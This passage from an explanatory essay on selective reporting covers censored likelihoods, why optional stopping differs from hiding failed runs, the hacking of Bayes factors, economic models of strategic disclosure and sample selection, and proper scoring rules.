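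To interpret a report correctly, the evaluator needs the probability of receiving it. Write θ for the unknown quantity, such as the coin's rate of heads. Suppose a reporter runs an experiment and shows the data only if some event E occurs, such as an impressive result. Otherwise the reporter hides the data and runs the experiment again. Data x that satisfy E can reach the evaluator from the first attempt, from the second after one hidden failure, from the third after two, and so on. Adding up these chances gives

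p(x | θ) × [1 + (1 − P(E | θ)) + (1 − P(E | θ))² + …] = p(x | θ) / P(E | θ)

Here p(x | θ) is the plain likelihood, and P(E | θ) is the chance that a single attempt produces something the reporter will show. The right-hand side is the censored likelihood. To compare two possible values, θ₁ and θ₀, we divide one censored likelihood by the other:

censored ratio = plain ratio × P(E | θ₀) / P(E | θ₁)

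The plain ratio is correct only if E is equally likely under both values. A reporter who wants to promote θ₁ will usually show results that are more common when θ₁ is true, so the correction usually shrinks the ratio.

*Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking* (Giordano, 2025) gives an extreme case. A dishonest research assistant takes measurements that scatter around θ with a standard deviation of about 0.3, but reports only one that is very close to 20. Anyone who treats it as an ordinary measurement will conclude that θ is about 20, but the assistant would eventually have got such a measurement whatever θ was. The censored likelihood accounts for this by dividing the plain likelihood by the chance of getting a measurement that close to 20. Both vary with θ in almost exactly the same way, so they cancel, leaving a censored likelihood that is the same for every θ and a posterior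 equal to the prior.

The formula assumes that every attempt measures the same θ and that the evaluator doesn't know how many attempts failed. If the reporter discloses that j attempts failed before the successful one, the likelihood becomes

p(x | θ) × (1 − P(E | θ))ʲ

With no failures, this is the plain likelihood, so a reporter's willingness to hide a bad result does not distort the ratio for an evaluator who knows there was only one attempt. The distortion comes from attempts the evaluator doesn't know about.

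### Why stopping early differs from hiding

The same formula shows why the plain likelihood remains correct under optional stopping. In *A careful look at a commonly cited case of purported Bayesian p-hacking* (2026), Giordano considers a reporter who keeps taking measurements until their average differs significantly from zero, then reports all of them. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this eventually happens for every θ, including zero, so P(E | θ) is always 1 and dividing by it leaves the likelihood unchanged.

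Giordano contrasts this with a reporter who shows a dataset only if its average falls between 19.99 and 20.01. Such datasets are common if θ is near 20 and almost impossible if θ is zero, so P(E | θ) varies enormously with θ and the plain likelihood is wrong. If θ is zero, the reporter would have to run the experiment a huge number of times to get such a dataset, and hide nearly all the results. He calls this an extreme case of the file drawer problem, the tendency for unwanted results to stay unpublished.

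For the Bayesian, stopping at significance mainly affects how much data is collected. The experiment ends quickly if θ is far from zero but may continue for a very long time if θ is close to zero.

Statisticians make a similar distinction when analysing incomplete data. Values are missing at random if the chance that a value is missing depends only on values the analyst can see. The analyst can then normally use the likelihood of the observed values without modelling why the others are missing. If a reporter stops after six flips because of what those flips showed, and reports all six, the seventh is missing at random. Flips that a reporter deletes for landing tails are not, because whether each one is missing depends on a result the evaluator can't see.

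Both conditions can hold or fail under a single stopping rule, depending on what the reporter does with the failures. The Scientist in Yudkowsky's dialogue wanted to keep flipping until he had more heads than tails. Suppose he tries this with the coin that favours heads or tails by 2 to 1. A heads-biased coin is certain to put heads ahead at some point, while a tails-biased coin does so only half the time. At the moment heads take the lead there is exactly one more head than tails, so the plain ratio is 2 to 1 for a heads bias. If the Scientist reports every run, including those he gives up on, that ratio is correct. If he instead abandons and hides the runs that fall hopelessly behind, and starts again until one succeeds, the ratio is

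2 × (1/2)/1 = 1

The flips he shows are the same in either case, but in the second they are worth nothing.

Defenders of the Bayesian position did limit their claim to experiments that are certain to end. Giordano quotes a 1963 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Savage, which supports ignoring a stopping criterion that is "sure to be satisfied sooner or later". To illustrate a stopping rule that does matter, they described a naturalist who counts no lions drinking at a watering hole because lions chased him away before he could see any drink. They admitted that they could not think of a serious example. James Berger's textbook on Bayesian analysis includes the same restriction, but several pages before the principle that depends on it. Giordano suspects that readers who remember the principle but miss the restriction conclude that nobody can p-hack a Bayesian.

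### How many attempts does it take?

The simulation in Yudkowsky's dialogue found that a fair coin reached a ratio of 20 to 1 for a 55% coin in 1.4% of runs. A reporter who can hide failed runs doesn't have to accept those odds. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.014)ᵏ

The chance that at least one run succeeds is 25% for 20 runs and 76% for 100. On average, the reporter needs about 71 runs to get a success, and can then truthfully publish every flip of that run. If each run had the maximum 5% chance of success that Ville's inequality allows, at least one run would succeed 64% of the time with 20 runs and more than 99% of the time with 100.

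Each head multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.1, so a run that stops on first reaching 20 ends with a ratio between 20 and 22. Every successful sequence is therefore 20 to 22 times as likely under the 55% coin as under the fair coin, and so is the event of success. The correction divides the ratio for the published sequence by the ratio for success. Both are between 20 and 22, so if the reporter would have kept trying until a run succeeded, the published ratio of 20 to 1 should be about 1 to 1.

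Disclosing the failures would also let the evaluator correct the ratio. A run succeeds about 29% of the time with the 55% coin and 1.4% of the time with the fair one, so each failure multiplies the ratio by about 0.71/0.986, or 0.72. About nine failures cancel the 20 to 1 ratio, even if the evaluator knows only that those runs failed.

E-values allow a simpler correction. Suppose a reporter obtains k e-values and shows only the largest. The largest cannot exceed the sum of all k, and under the null hypothesis the expected value of that sum is at most k. Therefore

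E[largest] / k ≤ k / k = 1

The largest e-value from k attempts, divided by k, is also an e-value, even if the experiments share data. This correction requires only the number of attempts, which selective reporters tend to leave out. If the largest e-value from 20 attempts is 20, the corrected value is 1. A corrected value of 20 would require a largest e-value of 400.

The proof requires the reporter to fix the number of attempts in advance. A reporter who continues until something works could make increasingly large bets and eventually beat any correction that only divides by the number of attempts so far. A safe alternative is to divide the e-value from attempt k by k(k + 1). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the expected total again stays at or below 1. Under this rule, a reporter who succeeds on the third attempt divides by 12 rather than 3.

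Dividing the largest likelihood ratio by k, the number of results it was chosen from, limits false alarms but doesn't measure the evidence. Suppose there are ten independent measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and the true mean is either 1 or 0. A single measurement of exactly 1 favours the mean of 1 by 1.65 to 1. If the reporter discloses that it was the largest of ten, dividing by ten gives 0.16, which only means that the report isn't counted as evidence against the mean of 0. But the disclosure also shows that the other nine measurements were below 1. The chance of this is 21% if the mean is 0 and only 0.2% if the mean is 1. Combining this with the 1.65 gives about 66 to 1 in favour of the mean of 0, although the reported ratio favoured the mean of 1.

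The argument also applies when the reporter chooses part of a dataset, because we can divide the ratio by the number of parts the reporter could have chosen. *Deception by cherry picking* proposes a similar theorem, without proving it, that would subtract the length of the shortest description of the chosen sample from the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose the reporter's 100 flips, with 70 heads, were consecutive. There are 1,901 ways to choose 100 consecutive flips out of 2,000, so dividing the trillion to one ratio by 1,901 still leaves more than 500 million to one. If the reporter could have picked any 100 flips, there are more than 10¹⁷⁰ possible choices, and no evidence for a heads bias remains.

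### The reporter's likelihood and the reader's

An honest scientist can produce the same problem by leaving out boring results. In *My likelihood depends on your frequency properties*, Lumley (2014) imagines two scientists, Alice and Bob. Alice studies many possible effects. When she finds strong evidence for one, she publishes the likelihood ratio. Otherwise, she reports only that there wasn't enough evidence. Bob cannot afford his own experiments and relies on her papers.

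Alice's conclusions about an effect depend only on her data, but Bob's also depend on how often she finds strong evidence when an effect exists and how often she does when it doesn't. These are frequentist error rates, which Alice never uses. If Bob only multiplies the likelihood ratios she publishes, he will eventually believe in every effect she studies, because she leaves out the ratios that count against them.

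Suppose Alice runs 20 studies of an effect that does not exist. Each study would have an 80% chance of yielding strong evidence if the effect were real, and has a 5% chance of yielding it by chance. On average, one study succeeds. If Bob knows only about that success, the likelihood ratio in favour of the effect is 0.80/0.05, or 16 to 1. Each of the other 19 studies favours no effect by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75 to 1. Together, the 20 studies favour no effect by about 450 billion to 1.

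Bob can recover all this if Alice mentions every study, even in a single line. In another of Lumley's scenarios, she publishes the ratios for all her secondary effects if any is strong, and otherwise doesn't mention them. Bob then needs to know how many effects she examined to interpret a paper that omits them.

### Hacking a Bayes factor

Psychologists have tested whether the usual p-hacking tactics also work on Bayesian measures. In an earlier study, Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues deliberately produced the absurd finding that listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes undergraduates 1.4 years younger. They made the result significant at the 5% level by peeking at the data while collecting it, dropping one of the experimental conditions, and choosing a convenient variable to adjust for. Simonsohn (2014), in *Posterior-Hacking*, put the same selected result through a Bayesian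 calculation and got a 95% interval that supported the effect about as strongly as the ordinary confidence interval.

He also simulated comparisons between two groups with no real difference. He set the simulated researcher's target as either p < 0.01 or a Bayes factor above 3, a cut-off that many Bayesians propose, because the two thresholds are about equally demanding under the standard alternative hypothesis. The researcher could test 20 people per group and add ten more if needed, choose among three outcome measures, drop a condition, and remove outliers.

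| Tactics available | False p < 0.01 | False Bayes factor above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding ten people per group after a look at the data | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| All four tactics | 20.1% | 20.8% |

Simonsohn concludes that selective reporting harms Bayesian inference as much as it harms p-values. The simulation supports this for researchers who report against a threshold, but it combines optional stopping with leaving results out. Adding participants, which is optional stopping, raised the false positive rate by less than one percentage point on its own. Most of the increase came when the researcher could also choose what to leave out. Simonsohn quotes a textbook by Gelman and colleagues, in which a full definition of the observed data "should include information on how the observed values arose".

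Changing the metric may not remove the motive for selective reporting. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023), a catalogue of p-hacking strategies, notes that supporters see the Bayes factor as a continuous measure that resists yes-or-no verdicts. Critics reply that, in practice, people treat a Bayes factor above a certain threshold as good enough. If journals prefer decisive evidence, researchers will still want to exceed that threshold.

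Researchers can also be selective about when they calculate a Bayes factor. A Bayes factor can support the null hypothesis more readily than a p-value can, so researchers may be tempted to run an ordinary significance test first and calculate a Bayes factor only if the result is not significant. A later survey on Data Colada, the blog where Simonsohn published his simulation, examined ten papers in *Psychological Science* and found that most seemed to use Bayes factors to present non-significant findings as support for the null.

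In *A cautionary note against selective applications of the Bayes factor*, Schreiner and Kunde (2024) ran two simulation studies in which they applied Bayes factors only to effects that had failed a significance test. When the effect was real, this severely overestimated the evidence for the null hypothesis. More informative priors reduced the bias, but Schreiner and Kunde still recommend using either significance tests or Bayes factors consistently.

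Each of these Bayes factors can be correct for its own study. If the effect is real, ten of the earlier studies, each with an 80% chance of detecting it, will produce on average eight successes and two failures. If researchers calculate Bayes factors only for the failures, a reader who combines them gets 4.75², or about 23 to 1, in favour of no effect. The eight successes would have contributed 16⁸, or about four billion to one, in favour of an effect. A reader of any one paper may not be misled much, but someone who collects Bayes factors from the literature will mostly find those from datasets that happened to show no effect.

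### What if the reader knows the rule?

One reply is that the theorems still hold for a reader who knows the reporting rule. The report is itself data with a probability under each hypothesis, so conservation of expected evidence applies to it. Take the reporter who names three random heads out of ten flips whenever there are at least three. A reader who knows this rule and starts at 50% has an 85% chance of hearing three heads and moving to 59%, and a 15% chance of hearing nothing and falling to 1%. The average is still 50%. A naive reader moves to 89% after hearing three heads and stays at 50% after hearing nothing, for an average of 83%. The reporter can therefore expect to raise the naive reader's probability, which would be impossible with a reader who knows the rule.

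Knowing the reporter's rule for choosing flips does not recover the information in the missing ones. A reader who sees all ten flips and guesses which way the coin leans will be right 86% of the time. A reader who sees three flips that the reporter picked blindly will be right 74% of the time. If the reporter instead picks three heads out of the ten, even a reader who knows the rule will be right only 65% of the time.

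How much the reader loses depends on the rule for choosing which flips to report, though. If the reporter lists every head, a reader who knows this can reconstruct all ten flips and is right 86% of the time. The report is completely one-sided, but the reader loses no information, which is why Davis concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind".

The reader's belief should also depend on whether the reporter has finished. In the comments under his essay, Yudkowsky says that belief should rise with each point a one-sided speaker makes, then drop sharply when the speaker stops, because no more points are coming. Suppose our reporter intends to name all the heads, one at a time and in random order. After the third, the reader's belief should be 59%, since there may be more. If the reporter then stops, it should fall to 6%.

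Few readers are certain how the reporter chose which flips to report, and even a little doubt can greatly reduce the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the reporter chose three flips blindly and a 10% chance that the reporter searched for three heads. The ratio drops from 8 to 3.5, because a searcher is far more likely to report three heads even if the coin is biased toward tails. With that coin, a search finds three heads 70% of the time, while three blindly chosen flips are all heads only 4% of the time.

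Hearing from many reporters helps if they have different habits, since one who hides tails will stand out. Davis worries more about communities in which everyone is under the same pressure. Davis's model has three welcome facts, three unwelcome and three neutral, and people face punishment if they mention more than one unwelcome fact for every three welcome ones. Davis scores public discussion by how evenly it covers the nine facts. Equal coverage scores 3.17, and a ban on all unwelcome facts scores 2.58. If people obey the limit but mention different unwelcome facts, the score is 3.03, because every fact still comes up, though the unwelcome ones come up a third as often. Davis warns that the assumptions are invented, but the model does show that partial omissions do less damage when people don't all omit the same things.

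### Does hiding tests change an error rate?

A more radical reply is that hidden tests do not affect the error rate of the reported test. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, contrasts two philosophies of significance testing. In the error statistical approach, which Mayo defends, the error rate is a property of the researcher's whole procedure. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level and reports only the significant ones, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so the stated 5% is wrong. In what Rubin calls the formal inference approach, the error rate applies to the inference the researcher reports. A claim about one null hypothesis has an error rate of 5%, and the 64% applies to a claim the researcher never made, that at least one of the 20 null hypotheses is false.

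Rubin describes a researcher who compares two groups and gets p = 0.061, removes an outlier, gets p = 0.032, and reports only the second test. An error statistician would put the error rate for two tests at up to 9.8%. The real figure should be lower, because that calculation assumes independent tests and these two share nearly all their data. Rubin says the second test has its own null hypothesis and 5% error rate. He adds that nobody can calculate the error rate of the whole procedure anyway, because a researcher who keeps testing until a result is significant might stop after two tests on one occasion and ten on another.

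He compares selective reporting to testing 20 athletes for illicit drugs and publicizing only the one positive result, and he argues that this doesn't make that athlete's test less accurate. He is right about the likelihood ratio, which is the same for that athlete whether or not anyone tested the others. If the evaluator's prior reflects how common doping is, the posterior is right too. But suppose an official tests one athlete 20 times and publishes the only positive. The 19 hidden negatives are evidence about the same athlete, so an evaluator who doesn't know about them will reach the wrong conclusion. Repeated attempts to establish a single claim are more like the second case, whatever error rate we assign to the published test.

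Rubin accepts part of this. He discusses a researcher who finds a significant result for green jelly beans, hides 19 non-significant results for other colours, and claims that jelly beans cause acne. He argues that the omission biases this broader claim only if the hidden results are relevant to it and count as evidence that there is no effect. A null result for M&Ms would be irrelevant. Null results from weak tests are, in his view, only an absence of evidence, and readers can ignore them unless there is a meta-analysis.

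The exception for weak tests is hard to defend when a researcher runs many weak tests. Suppose each test had only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, and that jelly beans of every colour have the same effect if they have any. A non-significant result then barely favours no effect, by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19 to 1. But nineteen of them together favour no effect by 26 to 1, while the significant result for green favours an effect by only 0.20/0.05, or 4 to 1, so the full set of results is evidence against the claim that the researcher published.

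Rubin would rely on critical discussion to expose such omissions. He expects reviewers to ask why someone with a theory about jelly beans tested only the green ones, and thinks such questions can also reveal tests the researcher never considered. This works well for the jelly beans because the other colours are obvious. Reviewers would find it harder to ask about an outlier, a dropped condition or a twentieth repeat of the same experiment, because the published report gives them no reason to suspect that these exist.

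## What a reader can infer from silence: models of strategic disclosure

Reviewers cannot ask about a test that left no trace in the paper, but they can wonder why an expected result is missing. Since about 1980, economists have studied this suspicion with models in which a reporter can hide evidence but cannot forge it, and the evaluator knows what the reporter wants. In the simplest model, the evaluator's suspicion forces the reporter to disclose everything. Much of the later work explains why real reporters still withhold evidence.

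### Why silence can reveal everything

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates the argument with student grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and every student can show a genuine transcript. If only students with at least 3.8 do so, the silent ones range from 2.0 to 3.8, and an employer will expect 2.9 from them. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now do better by showing their transcripts. Once they do, the employer will expect 2.45 from those still silent, so everyone above 2.45 discloses too. The expected average then falls to about 2.23, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only students at 2.0 have nothing to gain from disclosure.

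Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of the argument in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) credits essentially the same proof to an earlier working paper by Grossman. Milgrom's reporter is a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The salesman may be as vague as he likes but may not say anything false. He could say, for example, that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, though a buyer might infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much.

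The proof relies on the salesman always being able to show all his data. Any other report he chooses must therefore leave the buyer at least as optimistic as the full data would. But the buyer's expectation, averaged over all the data the salesman might have, is the same whether the buyer sees the data or only the reports, by the same reasoning as conservation of expected evidence. Since the averages are equal and no report leaves the buyer less optimistic than the data would, no report can leave the buyer more optimistic either, so the buyer learns everything relevant to the purchase.

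Milgrom points out that this model takes verification to an extreme, because the buyer has to be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the data. A reader of a scientific paper can rarely check that statement and may also not be suspicious enough, a possibility economists have tested in laboratory experiments.

Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and proving it costs the reporter c. If every reporter with quality below a threshold T stays silent, the evaluator values a silent reporter at T/2. A reporter at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing, which yields T − c, and staying silent, which yields T/2, so T = 2c. If c is 0.1, reporters with quality below 0.2 stay silent. Smith notes that a firm in this position would rather commit never to disclose, because disclosure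 costs it money without raising its expected price.

### When the reporter may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. He answered that investors may not know whether the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can then pass for one with no news, because managers with no news cannot prove that they have none. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the same idea.

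Take quality between 0 and 1 again, with free disclosure, and suppose the reporter has evidence of it with probability q. Reporters with evidence stay silent if their quality is below T. The silent group then contains a share 1 − q of all reporters who have no evidence, with an average quality of 1/2, and a share qT who are hiding evidence, with an average quality of T/2. The evaluator values silence at the average of the whole group. A reporter at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so

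T = [(1 − q)/2 + qT²/2] / [(1 − q) + qT]

Multiplying out gives qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

T = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

When q = 0.5, √(1 − q) is 0.707 and T is 0.707/1.707, or 0.41. When q = 0.9, T is 0.316/1.316, or 0.24.

| Chance that the reporter has evidence | Reporters with evidence stay silent below | Share of all reporters who are silent | Share of silent reporters who are hiding evidence |
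|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A small doubt about whether evidence exists therefore lets many more reporters stay silent. In the last row, only 1% of reporters have no evidence, but 10% say nothing. The evaluator can't tell which of the silent reporters are withholding evidence, so it values them all at 0.09, even though those with no evidence have an average quality of 0.5.

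The evaluator's estimates are still right on average, but a naive reader's are too high. A naive reader assumes that a silent reporter has no evidence and estimates 0.5, so reporters hide any evidence below 0.5. With q = 0.9, the reader sees evidence 45% of the time, averaging 0.75, and assumes 0.5 the rest of the time. The reader's average estimate is therefore 0.61, compared with a true average of 0.5.

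Smith thinks Dye's model suits drug and biotech companies, whose trials produce verifiable results at times outsiders can't predict. The model is less convincing for earnings forecasts, since a firm almost always knows something about its own earnings. Managers also announce bad news more often than such models can explain, according to estimates Smith cites. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear that shareholders will sue them for keeping quiet.

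### Whether a tougher policy helps

An evaluator might try to do better by announcing a strict policy in advance, such as treating silence as zero quality. The economists Hart, Kremer and Perry have studied when committing to a reward policy gives the evaluator no advantage in what they call evidence games. Dye's model is simple enough that one can check by hand whether commitment helps.

Suppose the evaluator wants each reporter's reward to match their quality, and measures the cost of a mistake by its square. The evaluator pays s for silence and the true quality for disclosed evidence, so reporters with evidence of quality below s stay silent. The average cost is

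(1 − q) × [1/12 + (s − 1/2)²] + q × s³/3

The first part of the loss comes from reporters with no evidence, and the second from those who hide it. With q = 0.5, valuing silence at 0 brings out all the evidence, but the average loss is 0.167 because the policy penalizes the half of reporters who have none. Valuing silence at 0.5 reduces the loss to 0.063. The best choice is 0.41, with a loss of 0.057, and this is the same value the evaluator would give silence without committing to a policy.

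To see why, consider a slightly lower payment for silence. The only reporters who switch to disclosing have a quality of almost exactly s, and they receive about s either way. The change therefore matters only for those who stay silent, and they already receive the best payment for them, which is their average quality. Paying extra for bad results does not help either, because a reporter will disclose one only if it pays at least as much as silence.

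This argument assumes that the evidence already exists and that the evaluator cares only about accurate rewards. Commitment can be worthwhile if it changes how much evidence the reporter collects.

Penalties for hiding evidence can reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studies a seller who owes damages if buyers later find out that he withheld an estimate of an asset's value. If damages are proportional to the buyer's overpayment, raising them, or the chance of catching him, can make him disclose less often. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. A seller whose estimate is just below that price would owe almost nothing, so the higher price makes silence more attractive to him. The effect disappears if the expected damages exceed the overpayment, since hiding a low estimate would then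 always lose money.

### Showing the best of many results

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's results. The salesman then shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) ask whether an evaluator learns more from results selected by the reporter or from the same number of randomly chosen results. Selection can help the evaluator if they know how many results the reporter had to choose from. Suppose each result equals the true value plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten results exceeds the true value by 1.54 on average. The evaluator can subtract 1.54, which leaves an error with a standard deviation of 0.59, about the same as for the average of three random results.

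The best of ten is so informative here because normal noise very rarely produces extreme values, and the highest result is seldom far above the others. Exponential noise has a thicker upper tail, so the best of ten is more often an outlier. With exponential noise, the error in the best result has a standard deviation of 1.24, compared with 1 for a result chosen at random, so selection harms even an evaluator who corrects for it.

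Di Tillio and colleagues give an exact condition for when the evaluator sees a single result. Let F(x) be the probability that the noise is at most x. The best of k results then has noise with distribution F(x)ᵏ. Choosing from more results always helps the evaluator if the logarithm of −log F(x) curves downwards, and always harms the evaluator if it curves upwards. If it is a straight line, selection makes no difference. This happens with the Gumbel distribution, F(x) = exp(−e⁻ˣ), for which

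F(x)ᵏ = exp(−k e⁻ˣ) = F(x − log k)

The best of k results has the same noise distribution as a randomly chosen one, shifted up by log k, and the evaluator can subtract the shift.

Showing the best result and showing the worst cannot both be harmful in this way. Suppose someone draws two results and tosses a coin to decide whether to show the higher or the lower. An evaluator who doesn't know how the coin landed has a random result. Learning whether that result was the higher or the lower can only help. If the noise is symmetric, the best and worst results are equally informative, so selecting the best can't be harmful for every decision.

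These benefits disappear if the evaluator doesn't know about the selection. Suppose the evaluator must accept or reject a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, and both mistakes are equally bad. Results average 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, with normal noise as before. An evaluator who sees a random result should accept the claim if the result exceeds 0.5. A naive evaluator uses the same cut-off for a selected result, but if the result is the best of ten, the cut-off should be 1.95.

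| Result shown | Evaluator's cut-off | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| Best of two | 0.5 (naive) | 52% | 10% |
| Best of ten | 0.5 (naive) | 98% | Almost none |
| Best of ten | 1.95 (informed) | 23% | 15% |

With the best of two, the naive reader accepts more false claims but rejects fewer true ones, and Di Tillio and colleagues show that these changes exactly cancel when the decision is this evenly balanced. As the reporter chooses from more results, the naive reader ends up accepting everything. Di Tillio and colleagues also consider a reader who expects selection but doesn't know how many results the reporter chose from. A little uncertainty leaves the benefits intact, but they warn that a lot tends to be harmful. They leave the general problem open.

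How the reporter selects results also matters. Instead of showing the best of a fixed number of results, the reporter might repeat an experiment until a result passes a fixed bar, the case the censored likelihood describes. With normal noise, raising the bar always makes the result less informative, even if the evaluator knows where the bar is. Measured by Fisher information, a standard measure of how informative data are about an unknown quantity, a result that had to exceed the true value carries 36% as much information as a random result. If the bar is two standard deviations above the true value, this falls to 11%. Most results that pass a high bar are only just above it, whatever the true value is, so the evaluator learns little from seeing one.

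### Research that the evaluator cannot see

The reporter usually decides how many experiments to run, and the evaluator may never learn the number. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, models a biased reporter in this position. The reporter does more research than one whose effort is visible, discloses all of it, and ends up worse off.

Suppose the evaluator expects ten experiments. A reporter who ran eight and shows all eight looks the same as one who ran ten and hid two bad results. The evaluator will mark both down, so the honest reporter runs all ten to avoid suspicion. Henry's subtitle calls this "the cost of proving your honesty", since eight might have been enough if the evaluator could have seen how many were run.

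Henry finds that a law requiring reporters to disclose every result can do harm, because society may benefit from the extra research that the law would discourage. He also identifies cases in which the reporter withholds evidence, and the law looks more attractive in those cases. Full voluntary disclosure seems most plausible when the evaluator knows roughly how much research to expect, as with a drug that normally goes through a set series of trials. It seems less plausible for a dataset that a researcher can reanalyse in minutes, since nobody outside knows how many analyses to expect.

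An evaluator who has to spend time or money on every result may gain by committing to look at only one. In a model by Di Tillio and colleagues, a reporter who knows this will run many experiments if they are cheap and show only the best result. With normally distributed noise, the best of a large enough number of results reveals the truth almost exactly, and the evaluator has to examine only that one. When experiments are cheap enough, the evaluator does better this way than by letting the reporter disclose everything.

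This policy would be risky to copy because the evaluator has to infer the number of experiments from the reporter's costs, and accuracy improves slowly as that number grows. Even the best of 100 results has an error with a standard deviation of 0.43, which is less accurate than averaging six random results.

### Reporters with opposite interests

Courts and debates rely on opponents to expose what a reporter leaves out. In 1986, Milgrom and John Roberts studied the conditions under which competition between reporters brings out all the evidence.

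The easiest case is two reporters with opposite aims who hold the same evidence. Every relevant result helps one of them, so together they report them all. Suppose the coin that lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time is flipped ten times. If three flips were heads, one reporter reports those three and the other reports the seven tails. A naive reader who multiplies the likelihood ratios gets 1 to 16 for a heads bias, which is correct. The reader doesn't need to know the reporters' motives or how many flips there were.

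Evidence can stay hidden if only one side has it. Suppose again that quality lies between 0 and 1, and that one reporter wants the evaluator to think it is high while the other wants the evaluator to think it is low. Each has evidence of quality with a probability of 50%, independently of the other. By symmetry, the evaluator estimates quality at 0.5 when both are silent, so the first reporter discloses only quality above 0.5 and the second only quality below it. At least one of them has the evidence 75% of the time, but the evaluator sees it only 50% of the time, because half of the time the reporter who would gain from disclosing it doesn't have it. If the reporters always either both have the evidence or both lack it, the evaluator sees it whenever they have it.

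Limits on space can also prevent competing reporters from informing the evaluator. Suppose each reporter may name at most three of the ten flips, picked at random from those that help their case. If there are between three and seven heads, one reporter names three heads and the other names three tails. This happens about 70% of the time whichever way the coin leans, so these reports tell the evaluator nothing about the lean, even if the evaluator knows how both reporters chose.

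Opponents also have no reason to reveal something that harms them both. Two companies selling similar drugs may argue over which works better without mentioning a side effect that both drugs have.

Di Tillio and colleagues analyse a case where opponents remove evidence instead of adding it. In many trials, the lawyers on each side can reject a certain number of jurors. Suppose a judge will rely on one juror's opinion of how guilty the defendant is, and the lawyers know what each juror thinks. The prosecution rejects the most lenient jurors and the defence rejects an equal number of the harshest, leaving the one in the middle. With three jurors whose opinions have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the middle opinion has an error of 0.67, compared with 1 for a juror picked at random and 0.58 for the average of all three.

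### How hard it is to model a selective speaker

In all these models, the evaluator has a short list of things the reporter might do. Demski (2020), in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argues that without such a list, it can be extremely difficult to work out what a selective speaker's statements imply, even if the speaker follows a rule so simple that the listener can predict the next statement.

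Demski makes three assumptions about the listener:

- The listener gives some probability to the speaker listing any set of statements that a computer program could list.
- The listener believes that the speaker may leave things out but never says anything false, so any statement the speaker makes has a probability of 1.
- The probabilities the listener gives to a statement and its negation add up to at most 1.

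No computer program can calculate the beliefs of a listener who satisfies all three assumptions. Suppose a speaker lists everything that follows from the usual axioms of arithmetic, one theorem at a time. A simple program can do this, so the listener thinks it possible. As the theorems keep coming, the listener can become more than 50% sure that the speaker is doing this. From then on, the listener must give every theorem a probability above 50%, including those not yet stated, because the speaker will probably state it and is always right. By the third assumption, the listener must also give every statement that the axioms disprove a probability below 50%.

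A program that could calculate these probabilities could therefore separate all provable statements from all disprovable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do. The problem is hard because the listener must judge statements now in light of everything the speaker might eventually say, even though predicting the speaker's next theorem may be easy.

Demski acknowledges that the assumption of honesty may seem strong, but the same steps work with a slightly weaker one. It is enough for the listener to always give the speaker's statements a probability of at least 90%, because the listener only has to become a little surer of what the speaker is doing.

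Dropping the first assumption is more promising. A listener can consider only a few plausible reporting rules, like the earlier reader who allowed for only two ways of choosing flips. This makes the calculation easy, but the listener may be badly wrong if the reporter uses a rule that isn't on the list.

Another objection is that the proof is more about the limits of logic than about selective reporting, since it relies on a speaker who states theorems. With a fixed number of coin flips or patient records and a finite list of possible rules, the calculation is always possible in principle. It may still take too long, because the reporter's choice of what to show can depend on every result, including the hidden ones.

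## Payment and scoring rules meant to reward honest reports

An evaluator who cannot tell what a reporter has omitted may still be able to make omission unprofitable. Economists and statisticians have designed scores and payments under which reporters do best by being honest. Most of these schemes reward reporting a number honestly, which is easier than rewarding a complete report.

### Honest forecasts on chosen questions

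A proper scoring rule is a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when forecasters state what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but states q expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

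Only the last term depends on the stated forecast, and it is smallest when q equals p. The other term, p(1 − p), depends on the forecaster's uncertainty, so a forecaster can reduce it by choosing easier questions.

Suppose a forecaster honestly gives one event a probability of 0.95 and another 0.6. The expected scores are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, an average of 0.144. If the forecaster answers only the first question, the average falls by two-thirds to 0.0475, even though the reported probability is still honest. Ranked by average score, this forecaster would place ahead of an equally good one who answered both questions.

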